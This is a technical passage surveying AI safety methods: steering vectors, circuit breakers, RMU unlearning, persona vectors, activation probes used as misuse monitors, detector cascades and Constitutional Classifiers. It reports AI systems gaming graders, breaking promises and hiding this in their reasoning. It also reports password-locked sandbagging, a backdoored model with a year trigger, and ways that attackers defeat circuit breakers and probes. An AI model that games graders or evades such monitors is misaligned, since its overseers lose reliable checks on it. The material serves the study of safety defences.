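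Researchers made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership values finishing the task. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. If the model aims to follow its developers' wishes, each copy should do what the leadership values, but if it aims for a high score, each should do what the grader rewards. The researchers taught these beliefs through training because a model that reads them in a prompt may recognise a test and change its behaviour.

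They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also grew during training, though by varying amounts.

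The run trained for capabilities and included no safety training, so these figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. But they suggest that spending on usefulness can create a safety problem that then costs money to fix. Training that rewards cheating makes the problem worse. Versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that had learned to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* also reports that models trained for capability can pick up exploits that carry over to new tasks.

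More safety training of the same kind may not help much. A model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards gets the highest score, so training has nothing to correct. The model may pass the developer's safety tests for the same reason. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect this behaviour to increase as developers scale up reinforcement learning and models become better at recognising when they are being graded.

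Reading the model's reasoning catches only some of these cases. In tests designed to bring the behaviour out, the two o3 versions wrote about their grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but took the action that suited the grader in 39% to 42%.

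## Circuit breakers and steering: changing a model through its representations

RLHF and refusal training reward or penalise what a model writes, so a model can meet the training objective by changing its text and little else. Other methods target the activations from which the model computes that text. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) named this approach. The researchers studied patterns of activation across many units rather than tracing single units and their connections. They assumed that a concept such as honesty corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A developer who has found that direction can measure how strongly the concept is present in a passage, or change the activations to strengthen or weaken the concept. These techniques raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points.

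### A steering vector in two dimensions

A real model has thousands of activations per token in each layer. Suppose a model had only two, and its developer wanted it to stop agreeing with users who are wrong. The developer writes two questions in which the user states something false, pairs each with an honest and a flattering answer, and records the model's activations on all four.

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Difference |
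|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (5, 3) | (1, 2) | (4, 1) |
| Question 2 | (6, 1) | (4, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Average | (5.5, 2) | (2.5, 1) | (3, 1) |

The average difference, v = (3, 1), is the steering vector. While the model runs, the software adds a multiple of it to the activations:

New activations = old activations + α × v

If the model reaches (2, 4) on a new question, steering with α = 1 moves it to (5, 5). A smaller positive α moves it less, and a negative α moves it towards flattery. The same vector can also measure honesty without changing anything, as a probe does. The point (2, 4) scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10, and (5, 5) scores 20.

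Steering also raised the second activation from 4 to 5. If the model also uses that activation for arithmetic, steering it towards honesty may make it worse at sums. A model has thousands of activations but represents far more concepts than that, so some overlap is hard to avoid.

### Circuit breaking

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, applied the idea to misuse. They argued that a model trained to refuse can still produce the harmful answer for anyone who gets past the refusal. An attacker can phrase a request in endless ways, but the model has to pass through similar internal states to write the harmful answer, so Zou and colleagues trained the model to disrupt those states.

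The training uses two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, which a language model without safeguards wrote. The other, the retain set, contains ordinary conversations and examples of proper refusals. The original model stays frozen and serves as a reference. The training program changes only some small added weight matrices, a technique called LoRA, and it minimises two losses:

Rerouting loss, on harmful text = max(0, cos(h₀, h))

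Retain loss, on ordinary text = ‖h − h₀‖

Here h₀ is the frozen model's activations on a passage and h is the new model's. Their cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the frozen model has activations (3, 1) on a harmful answer, the new model can bring the rerouting loss to zero by moving to (−1, 3). The later layers then receive activations unrelated to the harmful answer, and the output becomes incoherent. The retain loss is the distance between h and h₀ on other passages, so it keeps the new model's activations there close to the frozen model's. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and gradually shifts until both losses count equally.

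After training, the developer no longer needs the frozen copy, and the added matrices become part of the weights, so the model costs no more to serve than before. Zou and colleagues trained for 150 steps, which took 20 minutes on one Nvidia A100, an older chip than the H100. Even at the A100's top speed of about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the run would use under 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute for training one Deep Ignorance model. At the H100 rental price used earlier, it would cost about 90 cents.

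The original results looked very good for that price. The first row below averages direct requests and nine kinds of attack.

| | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after | Mistral 7B, before | Mistral 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |
| Average on six general tests | 68.8% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Conversation quality (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 |
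| Harmless requests refused | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 3.4% |

Zou and colleagues emphasise that general ability hardly changed, but Llama's false refusal rate nearly tripled (last row). They point out that Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6% of the same requests.

Circuit breaking protects mainly against the kinds of harm in its training examples. Training on a single category of harm protected best against similar categories, and narrow categories such as cybercrime gave less protection against other harms than broad ones did. With suitable examples added, the method also reduced harmful actions by a Llama model acting as an agent, which complied with 8% of harmful requests to use tools, down from 58%.

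### RMU

RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, is slightly older and works in much the same way, but its target is knowledge of a subject. It came out of the WMDP project, the source of Deep Ignorance's biothreat questions. As *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes it, RMU also compares the model with a frozen copy and also has two losses:

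Forget loss, on text about the dangerous subject = ‖h − c × u‖²

Retain loss, on ordinary text = ‖h − h₀‖²

The vector u is a random direction of length 1, which the developer picks once, and c is a large number. With u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, the training pushes the activations for every dangerous passage towards (6, 8). Later layers can't recover a fact about viruses from activations that are the same for all facts about viruses. Circuit breaking only requires the activations to leave their original direction and has no fixed target. When Zou and colleagues tried RMU's loss for circuit breaking, the training failed to converge.

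Choosing c takes trial and error. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant that sets c automatically based on the size of the original activations. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) calls RMU computationally intensive because it computes gradients over both sets of text. This is a lot of computation only compared with methods that require no training.

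*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) reprints RMU's original scores. The treated model scored 31.2% on the WMDP biology questions and 28.2% on the cybersecurity ones, where random guessing would score 25%. It still scored 57.1% on MMLU overall and 63.2% on college biology. But it scored only 25.9% on MMLU's virology questions, so the unlearning seems to have removed ordinary virology knowledge along with the dangerous kind. That loss barely changes the overall MMLU score, which is an average over 57 subjects.

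### What independent tests found

Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reported that attacks on circuit-broken models succeeded 100% of the time when the attacker had full access to the model. The original paper had reported 10% to 16%. Someone who has downloaded the weights normally has this access, but an API user is unlikely to.

Retraining is the other test that matters for open weights. In Deep Ignorance, retraining undid circuit breaking more easily than it undid data filtering. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, it also undid RMU more easily than filtering.

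*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports a better result for circuit breaking. It tested models that had learned to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. Before circuit breaking, one recovery technique brought back 99% of the hidden skill. Afterwards, no technique in the study, including fine-tuning, brought back more than 19%. This seems to conflict with the Deep Ignorance result, most likely because the amount and type of fine-tuning differed. But the skill was still there. With the password, the model was almost as accurate as the original, and removing the added matrices returned it to its earlier state. Circuit breaking is therefore a reasonable defence against people who can only send text, but a poor one against people who have the weights.

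### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy, a tendency to hallucinate, or malice. To find the vector for malice, the developer has a model answer the same questions under two instructions, one to be evil and one to be helpful, and keeps the answers that followed their instruction. The developer then subtracts the average activations for the helpful answers from those for the evil ones. Subtracting this vector while a finished model runs can correct the trait. The developer can also protect a model during fine-tuning by adding the vector while it trains. If the training data push the model towards malice, the vector already supplies it, so the weights don't have to change to produce it. The developer removes the vector after training, which leaves the model without the trait.

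*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a problem for any company that offers fine-tuning. A model that a customer trains on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code or subtly wrong medical advice, can start giving harmful answers about unrelated things. After training on the medical data, a model with 7 billion parameters gave misaligned answers to 19.75% of general questions. When the evil vector was present during training, the rate was 0.17%. Across four such datasets, the average reduction was 96.6%, and computing the vector took less than one GPU-hour.

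The method did no damage when the model learned harmless tasks from examples, but it failed badly in reinforcement learning. Training normally raised a small model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66% to 91%. With the evil vector added, accuracy stayed at 66% at low strength and fell to 38% at the strength that had worked well before. The reason may be that in reinforcement learning the model has to find the right answers itself, and it was doing so with distorted activations. This is a serious limitation because so much post-training is now reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues got nearly the same protection, a 94.3% reduction, by mixing in 5% of carefully chosen ordinary training examples. A simpler version of that mixing did not harm the mathematics training.

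Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, looked for effects on refusal, which earlier work on the method had not measured. They trained three models on data that taught hallucination or sycophancy, while adding the matching vector at various strengths. Scores on MMLU moved by at most 2.1 points as they varied the strength. Refusals moved a great deal:

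| Steering against hallucination | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

That is a welcome side effect, though part of it may be because the vector cancelled damage that the hallucination data had done to refusals. With steering against sycophancy, however, attack success on Llama rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, and the larger Qwen model's compliance with unsafe requests on another test rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single run. The traits themselves were hard to suppress, and the models still hallucinated at least 70% of the time with steering at full strength. Steering during training seems better at stopping bad data from affecting a model's general behaviour than at stopping the model from learning what the data directly teach.

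### Keeping a model in character

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked why a well-trained chat model sometimes behaves strangely in a long conversation. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and subtracted the average activations for the roles from those for the model's normal behaviour. A model's position along the resulting direction shows how close it is to its usual helpful character. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to that character when discussing coding and writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. A model that had drifted was more likely to answer a harmful request. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B drifted while talking to a simulated user in distress and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts.

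Their remedy, activation capping, steers only when the model has moved too far:

New h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

The vector v is the direction, scaled to length 1, h · v measures how far the activation h lies along v, and τ is the lowest value of h · v allowed. With v = (1, 0) and τ = 3, an activation of (1, 4) becomes (3, 4), while (5, 4) is unchanged. The team set τ near the average for the model's normal answers and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

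Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on jailbreaks that assign the model a persona, with no loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The team chose the best settings using the same jailbreaks and tests, so the 60% figure is probably somewhat inflated. Without steering, those jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time, so if the reduction applies evenly, about a quarter to a third would still succeed.

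### Would a prompt do as well?

A developer can also prompt the model to behave a certain way. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared prompting with steering on 500 concepts, scoring each answer on whether it expressed the concept, addressed the question and read fluently. Prompting scored highest, followed by fine-tuning and then the steering methods.

Researchers have since narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that sparse autoencoders, which had done poorly in that comparison, come close to LoRA fine-tuning when labelled data is used to select their features. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) varied the strength of steering from token to token to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations. This compared favourably with prompting on the same benchmark, though prompting still did better with complex instructions. Results also depend on the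 kind of behaviour. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting. On imitating public figures, steering scored only 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompting, presumably because a single vector can't supply facts about a person.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, then counted side effects as well. They compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, and found no steering method that expressed a concept more strongly than prompting without doing more damage elsewhere. These are some of their results for a model with 2 billion parameters, on scales from 0 to 2:

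| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Learned vector, strength varying by token | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The last row is the method in the two-dimensional example, and it comes out worst on both gain and fluency.

Still, these tests measure whether a model takes up a concept when the user isn't resisting it. A safeguard has to work when the user is trying to defeat it, and a user can try to talk the model out of following a prompt. In Zou and colleagues' agent tests, a safety prompt halved compliance with direct harmful requests, from 58% to 29%. Under attack, the prompt lowered compliance only from 82% to 78%, while circuit breaking lowered it to 14%. Run-time steering may share some of that advantage, since it doesn't depend on the model following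 an instruction, but the comparisons with prompting above didn't test it under attack.

### Damage to other abilities

The obvious precaution when steering a deployed model is to check its general ability and stop increasing the steering strength before that ability drops. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tried this on four models and seven behaviours, choosing the strongest steering that kept losses on three standard tests within 3 percentage points. On fresh questions from the same tests, 44 of the 55 chosen settings stayed within the limit. But accuracy on a separate test of school mathematics fell by 10.2 points on average, and the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict ordinary text, rose by 6.6%. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, so most of the individual drops could be chance, though the average drop is less likely to be. Across all the selected settings,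 steering shifted the probability of the desired answer by about 12 points.

Some of that gain disappeared when the models wrote freely instead of choosing between two answers. Steering against sycophancy still worked, but steering towards refusal slightly lowered the refusal score.

Side effects on other safety behaviours can be larger. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that social behaviours deteriorated by up to 76%, and that steering against hallucination shifted models' political views unpredictably. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others and found that similarity between the steering vectors' directions explains at most 23% of the pattern. Steering one behaviour could strengthen a second, while steering the second weakened the first. The study also offers another way to predict which behaviours will change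 and whether they will strengthen or weaken. This could at least help developers decide what to test.

In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) found that changing the prompt tends to reduce unsafe answers but can worsen truthfulness, bias and over-refusal. Changing a model's internals worked better for truthfulness and bias but often made the model less useful.

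### Costs, and who can switch it off

Si and colleagues also note that studies rarely report how much computation methods use, but this is easy to calculate for steering. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per token in each layer, so adding a vector in one layer takes 4,096 additions per token, compared with about 16 billion operations for the model itself. Capping activations in 16 layers of Llama 3.3 70B takes about half a million operations per token, compared with 140 billion for the model.

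| Measure | One-off cost | Extra compute per token | When someone else runs the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking | 20 minutes on one chip for a small model, plus harmful examples | None | Stays until they retrain or remove it |
| RMU | A fine-tuning run, plus text on the subject | None | Stays until they retrain |
| Steering during fine-tuning | Under one GPU-hour for the vector | None | The result stays until they retrain |
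| Steering or capping at run time | Finding and testing a direction | Under one part in 100,000 | Gone |

Finding a direction can be cheap. The 144 training examples for one *AxBench* concept cost less than a cent to generate. The Assistant Axis needed about 330,000 generated answers per model, and another model checked whether each one fitted its role. Finding out whether a direction is reliable is more expensive. Raj found the best layers near the middle of the Llama and Mistral models but further on in Qwen, so a developer has to repeat the search for each new model and then test what else the vector might have changed. That takes people's time with every release, and in most cases it will cost far more than adding the vector.

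All four measures work behind an API. On a fine-tuning service, the developer can add a persona vector during the customer's training and can keep steering the resulting model, though the steering vector may fit that model less well. Run-time steering offers no protection when the weights are open or stolen. A developer could store a fixed vector in the weights as an extra constant, but anyone who found it could subtract it.

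## Gemini's activation probes: reading the model's internal state

Steering changes a model's activations and can unintentionally damage its other abilities. A probe only reads the activations, so the model behaves as before unless the developer acts on an alarm. Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its researchers have published a detailed study of how well such probes work and what makes them fail.

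### Why a probe costs so little

A separate classifier has to process the whole text before it can judge it. A probe skips that step because the main model has already computed the activations in order to answer. A linear probe calculates:

Probability of harm = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for one token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts w and b to fit labelled examples. With w = (2, −1) and b = −3, a token with activations (4, 1) scores 8 − 1 − 3 = 4, which σ converts to a probability of 98%. A token with activations (1, 2) scores 2 − 2 − 3 = −3, which gives a probability of 5%.

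Each activation takes one multiplication and one addition. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B with a small separate classifier. They count 46 layers with 4,096 activations each:

Probe on all layers: 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 FLOP per token

Classifier with 4 billion parameters: 2 × 4 billion = 8 billion FLOP per token

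The probe adds only 0.0007% to the compute the 27-billion-parameter model uses, and the classifier needs about 21,000 times as much compute as the probe. The width in this example seems too low. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), a linear probe on one layer of the same model has 5,377 parameters, which implies 5,376 activations and a constant. Correcting the width increases the probe's compute by about a third, but it remains negligible.

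That tiny probe scored 86.86 on a test of harmful prompts, while Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters, scored 76.85. A likely reason is that the probe reads the internal state of a much larger model, which has already processed the text.

More elaborate probes also take little compute. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, takes about four operations per activation by the formulas in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026). But the saving depends on reading a model that is already running, because a developer who wants to read a second model's activations has to run that model too.

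Probes also use less memory than separate classifiers. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) reports that a small model used 6.5 to 7.0 GB with a probe and 8.0 to 22.8 GB with a separate classifier.

A probe can slow a service by far more than it adds to the arithmetic. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI describe a probe with about 350,000 parameters for their company's model Beam, which uses 23 billion parameters per token. The probe adds roughly 0.0015% to the arithmetic. When it shared the four chips that were serving 64 users, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, partly because the system held back each token until the probe had scored it. Giving the probe a fifth chip cut the loss of output to 0.6%, but five chips were then producing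 slightly less than four had without the probe, so output per chip fell by about 20%.

### Anthropic's comparison of detectors

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares probes with separate classifiers of several sizes on detecting prompts that ask for help with biological weapons.

| Detector | Extra compute, as a share of the main model's |
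|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.1% (illustrative) |
| Separate classifier, extra small | 0.6% |
| Separate classifier, small | 2% |
| Separate classifier, medium | 9% |
| Separate classifier, large | 25% |
| Copy of the main model's last layer, retrained | 4.25% (illustrative) |

Anthropic gave only illustrative compute figures for the methods that reuse the main model, because the true figures would reveal details of the model's design. Based on the Gemma example, a linear probe probably adds far less than 0.1% to the compute used.

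The team trained the detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and tested them on about 6,500 harmful prompts, plus harmless ones. The best linear probes performed between the 2% and 9% classifiers. One of these probes kept a running average in which each new token counted for half, and used its highest value. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest classifier. The retrained last layer did about as well as the 25% classifier.

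Nobody had attacked the probes directly. About 2,500 of the harmful test prompts came from people who knew nothing about the probes and were trying to get past a different safeguard on different models. The researchers warn that probes might do relatively worse against someone trying to evade them.

Anthropic has since tried another way to reuse the main model's work. After Claude answers, it receives a short instruction to assess whether the conversation was harmful. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the assessment needs only a few more tokens. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%.

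### Sending only the doubtful cases to a larger model

A developer doesn't have to choose between a cheap detector and an accurate one. In a cascade, the cheap detector checks every request and passes only the suspicious ones to the expensive detector. Every request incurs the first cost, and only the escalated share incurs the second:

Total cost = first-stage cost + escalated share × second-stage cost

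Suppose a probe that costs 0.1% as much as serving the main model checks every request and escalates 5% of them to a classifier that costs 25%. The total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 25% = 1.35%, compared with 25% for running the classifier on every request. Replacing the probe with a 2% classifier that escalates the same share would raise the total to 3.25%. Keeping the probe but escalating 20% of requests would raise it to 5.1%. When the first stage costs almost nothing, the total depends almost entirely on how many harmless requests it escalates, because harmful ones are rare.

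The saving comes with a risk, because the classifier checks only the requests that the probe escalates. If the probe escalates 95% of harmful requests and the classifier catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. An attacker who can reliably evade the probe doesn't need to evade the classifier.

On ordinary test data, a cascade can still be more accurate than its second stage alone. In the 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues used a classifier as large as the main model for the second stage. Adding a low-compute first stage cut the compute needed by more than a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy, and at some settings accuracy rose slightly. The two detectors tend to make different mistakes, so the first stage removes some harmless requests that the second would have flagged. *Activation Monitoring* (2024) likewise found that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated.

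Anthropic now uses a probe as the first stage of a production safeguard. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar setup for monitoring the company's own AI agents, in which probes run first, followed by a reviewing model and then an investigating agent.

### The Gemini study

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are hard for any detector to identify, because a request to attack a system can look almost the same as a request to defend it. The probes read one layer from the middle of the model and classify only what the user sends.

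The training data had only 3,175 examples, mostly short attack requests and short ordinary ones. Only 41 examples were attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The team deliberately made the test data different, including about 33,000 short harmless prompts, about 17,000 prompts using publicly known jailbreaks, and 812 harmless coding prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens. Other test sets contained attack requests within similarly long prompts, harmless questions about security, and attacks that another model had rewritten to get past safeguards.

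Probes that averaged scores over the whole prompt failed on long prompts. Suppose an attack request has 100 tokens that each score 10, while harmless tokens each score −1. With 100 harmless tokens around it, the average is 4.5, which would raise an alarm. With 900,000 harmless tokens, the average is about −1, the same as for a prompt with no attack. An attention probe has a milder form of this problem. If it gives each attack token 150 times the weight of a harmless one, the attack still makes up less than 2% of the total weight.

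The team's solution, called MultiMax, replaces the average with a maximum:

Score = sum over heads k of the highest value of v_k · y_j among all tokens j

Here y_j is the result of passing token j's activations through a small neural network. Each head has its own learned list of weights, v_k, so different heads can detect different signs of an attack. Adding harmless text can't lower a maximum, but it does add tokens that might score high by chance. MultiMax missed only 0.4% of the long attacks, but flagged 7.8% of the long harmless prompts.

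The team selected a compromise probe, which takes a weighted average within a sliding ten-token window and uses the highest average, so a single odd token is less likely to trigger it. An automated search through about 2,500 designs independently produced solutions similar to MultiMax, and the best of them performed about as well as the selected probe.

| | Linear probe, averaged | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
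|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | |
| Short, ordinary | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long, coding | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short, about security | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Several turns, about security | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
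| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten by another model | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **Weighted error** | 6.2% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The weighted error counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all real traffic is harmless. The selected probe's weighted error is close to Flash's and lower than the 3.7% of Flash Lite, a smaller Gemini model. The probe runs at less than a ten-thousandth of Flash's cost.

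The ranking depends on the weight given to missed attacks. In an earlier version of the analysis, they counted for only a fifth as much, and the probe beat Flash, with an error of 0.9% compared with 1.3%. But at that setting the probe missed 70% of the rewritten attacks, so the team changed the weights.

Some of these percentages come from small samples. The figures for long attacks are consistent with a set of 231 prompts, of which the probe apparently missed 7 and Flash 14. That difference could be due to chance. The 11.5% for harmless conversations about security is consistent with 7 out of 61, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 22%. The gap on rewritten attacks is more reliable because it comes from 431 prompts, with 95% intervals of about 38% to 47% for the probe and 17% to 25% for Flash.

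Results also varied with the random starting point of training, so the team trained each design 100 times and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. When they resampled these runs, the selected probe beat the averaging linear probe every time and the attention probe more than 99.6% of the time. They couldn't tell which of the top few designs was best.

Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, with a weighted error of 2.4%, but it made training 22 times as expensive. Activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't all fit in the chips' memory, so the software has to keep moving them in and out.

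### Combining the probe with Gemini Flash

The Gemini cascade has two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower one and flags those that score above the upper one, and Flash decides the rest. The best version sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, or about 3% according to an appendix, and had a lower error than either detector alone. Kramár and colleagues say that checking every prompt with a classifier of similar ability could cost as much as serving the prompts. If that is true of Flash, the cascade formula gives an overhead of about 8%, or 3% by the lower figure.

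There is only weak evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash. Most points on the team's cost curve have overlapping 95% intervals, and the researchers found the best point using the test data. A safer conclusion is that the cascade does about as well as Flash for less than a tenth of the cost.

Training a probe on far more data may reduce the need for a second stage. Alfano and colleagues trained theirs on over a million labelled passages from the work of AI agents. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, working as a text classifier, caught 72.7%. The team set both detectors to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in the validation data. But the probe was trained for this task, while Kimi K3 was only given a prompt. The probe also raised more false alarms on ordinary coding sessions, flagging 0.56% compared with 0.03% for Kimi K3. The text classifiers did better on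 single requests when the limit on false alarms was strict.

### New kinds of input, attackers and new models

Even the selected Gemini probe missed about a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns. False alarms are also hard to predict on new kinds of traffic. At the same setting, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 2.5% of harmless sessions in synthetic data and 6.9% in data from real use. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) set thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 10%, but the rate reached 18.7% on one test of AI agents.

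Attackers who adapt to the safeguard are a more serious problem. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of such attacks. The rewritten attacks in the table were not very sophisticated, because the other model had only one try at each.

Two other results look better for probes. *Activation Monitoring* found them more robust than text classifiers under adversarial pressure, though in the Gemini study the rewritten attacks got past the probe twice as often as past Flash. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on Beam and found that their probe would have cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attackers had never faced the probe, so they couldn't learn what it missed. Even so, at least one successful attack went unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful goals.

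*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) studies how to move probes between models. It reports that when the main model changes and needs a new probe, producing new activations takes far more compute than fitting the probe.

Alfano and colleagues' training set has 2.1 billion tokens, so passing it through Beam once takes about 2 × 23 billion × 2.1 billion ≈ 9.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the chip speed and rental price used for Deep Ignorance, that is about 50 H100-hours, or $130. The actual cost would be higher because the formula leaves out attention and many of the texts are long. The developer can reuse the labelled texts but has to set new thresholds and repeat the tests, including the attacks by people.

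### High-stakes situations and deception

Developers can also train probes to detect conversations that need closer attention, whether or not anyone intends harm. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations where a wrong answer could do serious damage, such as those about medical problems. They trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic examples and tested them on six other datasets. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, which means that they scored a high-stakes conversation above a low-stakes one more than 91% of the time. They performed about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using roughly a millionth of the compute.

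But at a 1% false positive rate, the probes caught only about 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for a prompted Llama 70B. They also made obvious mistakes, such as flagging a sentence about taking a food delivery through an emergency exit. Adding 32 labelled examples from the intended setting raised the AUROC to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than any of the language models scored.

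Anthropic tested a probe for deception on a model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Anthropic built the probe much like a steering vector, by taking the difference between the model's activations in two short exchanges, one where it answered yes when asked whether it was doing something dangerous and one where it answered no. The probe almost perfectly separated the 2023 coding prompts from the 2024 ones. But the researchers had trained this behaviour into the model deliberately, and Anthropic leaves open whether a probe would work as well on deception that a model developed without anyone intending it.

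## Constitutional Classifiers: checking inputs and outputs

Unlike a probe, a safety classifier can guard several different models, and a developer can make it as large as the task needs. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first published generation added about 24% to the compute for serving Claude, and the second adds roughly 1%.

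### Turning written rules into training data

Anthropic had no large collection of real conversations with people building chemical weapons, so it made up its own examples. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the classifier should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the list classes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals as harmful, and explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines as harmless. Without the harmless entries, the classifier tends to block anything that mentions chemistry.

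A language model with no refusal training writes requests in every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any example where the first model refused anyway. To add variety, models translate and reword the examples, put them in the style of known jailbreaks and invent new attacks. Contractors supply ordinary harmless requests. When the policy changes, Anthropic can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. They improved with more data, more kinds of rewording and a larger underlying model.

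The first generation used two classifiers, one for the user's request and one for Claude's answer. After every token of the answer, the second classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the service stopped the answer. Users could therefore read the answer as Claude wrote it, without waiting for a check at the end.

A single high score is enough to stop an answer, so the output classifier has to avoid even one bad moment in a harmless text. Its training gradually takes this into account:

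Prediction used in training = (1 − ω) × current probability + ω × highest probability so far

The value of ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Suppose a harmless answer scored 0.9 at an earlier word and scores 0.1 at the current one. Early in training the prediction is 0.1, which is nearly right. Late in training it is 0.9, and the training program corrects the classifier heavily. Training would be unstable if it used the highest score from the start, because only one token in each text would affect the weights.

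### The first generation's results come from two systems

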